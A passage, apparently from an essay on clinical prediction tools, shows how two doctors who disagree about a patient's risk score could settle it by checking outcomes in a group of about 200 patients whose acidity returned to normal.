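A dissenting model would not address the disagreement between Dr A and Dr B, because it gives reasons for a different prediction, while they may both accept the original prediction and differ over why. A dissent based on outcome figures could make Dr B doubt the prediction but have no effect on Dr A.

### Learning from the divergences

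A shared record might still help to resolve the doctors' disagreement if the hospital keeps it and checks what happened next. The energy scientists in Zhu and colleagues' example wanted an observation that their two theories predicted differently. For the doctors, the entry on where the answers diverge provides one in patients whose acidity returns to normal while their score stays near 40%. Dr A expects most of these patients to be fine, while Dr B expects about 40% to deteriorate.

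Suppose the hospital finds 200 such patients and allows for those saved by treatment. If only 20 deteriorated, their risk was no higher than average. Dr B would have to conclude, by Dr B's own standards, that the tool's track record does not extend to these patients, and could agree to cancel the call in future cases. If 80 deteriorated, Dr A's policy would have withdrawn help from 80 people who needed it. Dr A ought to find that disturbing, but hesitates to apply outcome figures to an individual. To convince Dr A, the hospital might have to find out what else was happening in those 80 patients' bodies.
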